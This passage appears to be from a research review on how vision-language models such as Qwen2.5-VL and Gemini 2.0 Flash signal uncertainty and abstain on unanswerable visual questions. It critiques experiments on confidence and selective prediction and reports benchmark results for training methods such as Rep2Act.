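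Even if this result were sound, it would not show whether the blurred figures lowered a model's confidence, or whether the model abstained on those that lowered it most. The token probabilities are from Qwen and cover all kinds of damage together, while the breakdown of abstention by kind of damage is from Claude, whose probabilities the researchers couldn't obtain. With an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL, researchers could measure both confidence and abstention on the same photographs.

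Ortiz varied the amount of visual evidence by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, once with up to 18 frames from each video and once with 6. The model stated its confidence in each answer as a number, and an external rule withheld answers below a fixed threshold. With up to 18 frames, withholding the less confident answers cut the error rate from 23.6% at almost full coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage.

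With 6 frames, the median stated confidence was still 0.9. Confidence computed from token probabilities, which Ortiz obtained with a separate prompt, also changed little. He concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know". But at the same threshold, the system answered about 30 fewer questions with 6 frames, a coverage of 53.7%, and its error rate was still about 9%. If confidence had not depended on the number of frames, coverage would have stayed the same and the error rate would probably have risen.

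The median does not show this because it can stay at 0.9 while many of the lower values fall. Some questions need only one frame, so there was no reason to expect confidence in those answers to drop. With about 160 answers left, an error rate of 9% has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so a modest loss of reliability could have gone unnoticed. Gemini's own option to abstain played little part in the experiment, so the results are evidence about selective prediction, not about whether Gemini declines to answer when frames are missing.

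### Turning the internal signal into abstention

Adding a steering vector to a text-only model's activations can change how often it abstains. He and Chen tried a related idea during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to decide whether to answer or abstain, and penalized it whenever its position along the answerability direction differed from the original model's position in the judgment condition. The penalty raised the share of correct decisions only from 76.7% to 77.3%.

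They attribute this to geometry. Switching from the direct prompt to the judgment prompt moved the average activations by 10.3 units along the answerability direction and 91.1 units perpendicular to it, so most of the change was not along that direction. There may also have been little room to improve the separation between the two kinds of question, since the direct prompt already separated them along that direction. The result doesn't rule out that pushing the activations strongly along the same direction while the model runs would make it abstain.

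Rep2Act, a more direct method, worked much better. It trains the model to first write a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" and then produce reasoning and a response consistent with it, much as Judge-Then-Solve does for text. A small classifier uses the model's activations to help choose the token. The share of correct decisions on VAD-R rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the larger one. The smaller model answered 86.7% of the answerable questions and abstained on 86.0% of the unanswerable ones.

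This improvement was much smaller on other benchmarks. The smaller model's correct decisions rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model did better with TUBench's own prompts. He and Chen stress that it then slightly beat GPT-4o at identifying unanswerable questions, but GPT-4o still made more correct decisions overall (66.7% compared with 64.9%). Training on photographs with small or hidden details taught the model to abstain on similar photographs, but helped much less with geometry problems, computer code or tables with missing cells.
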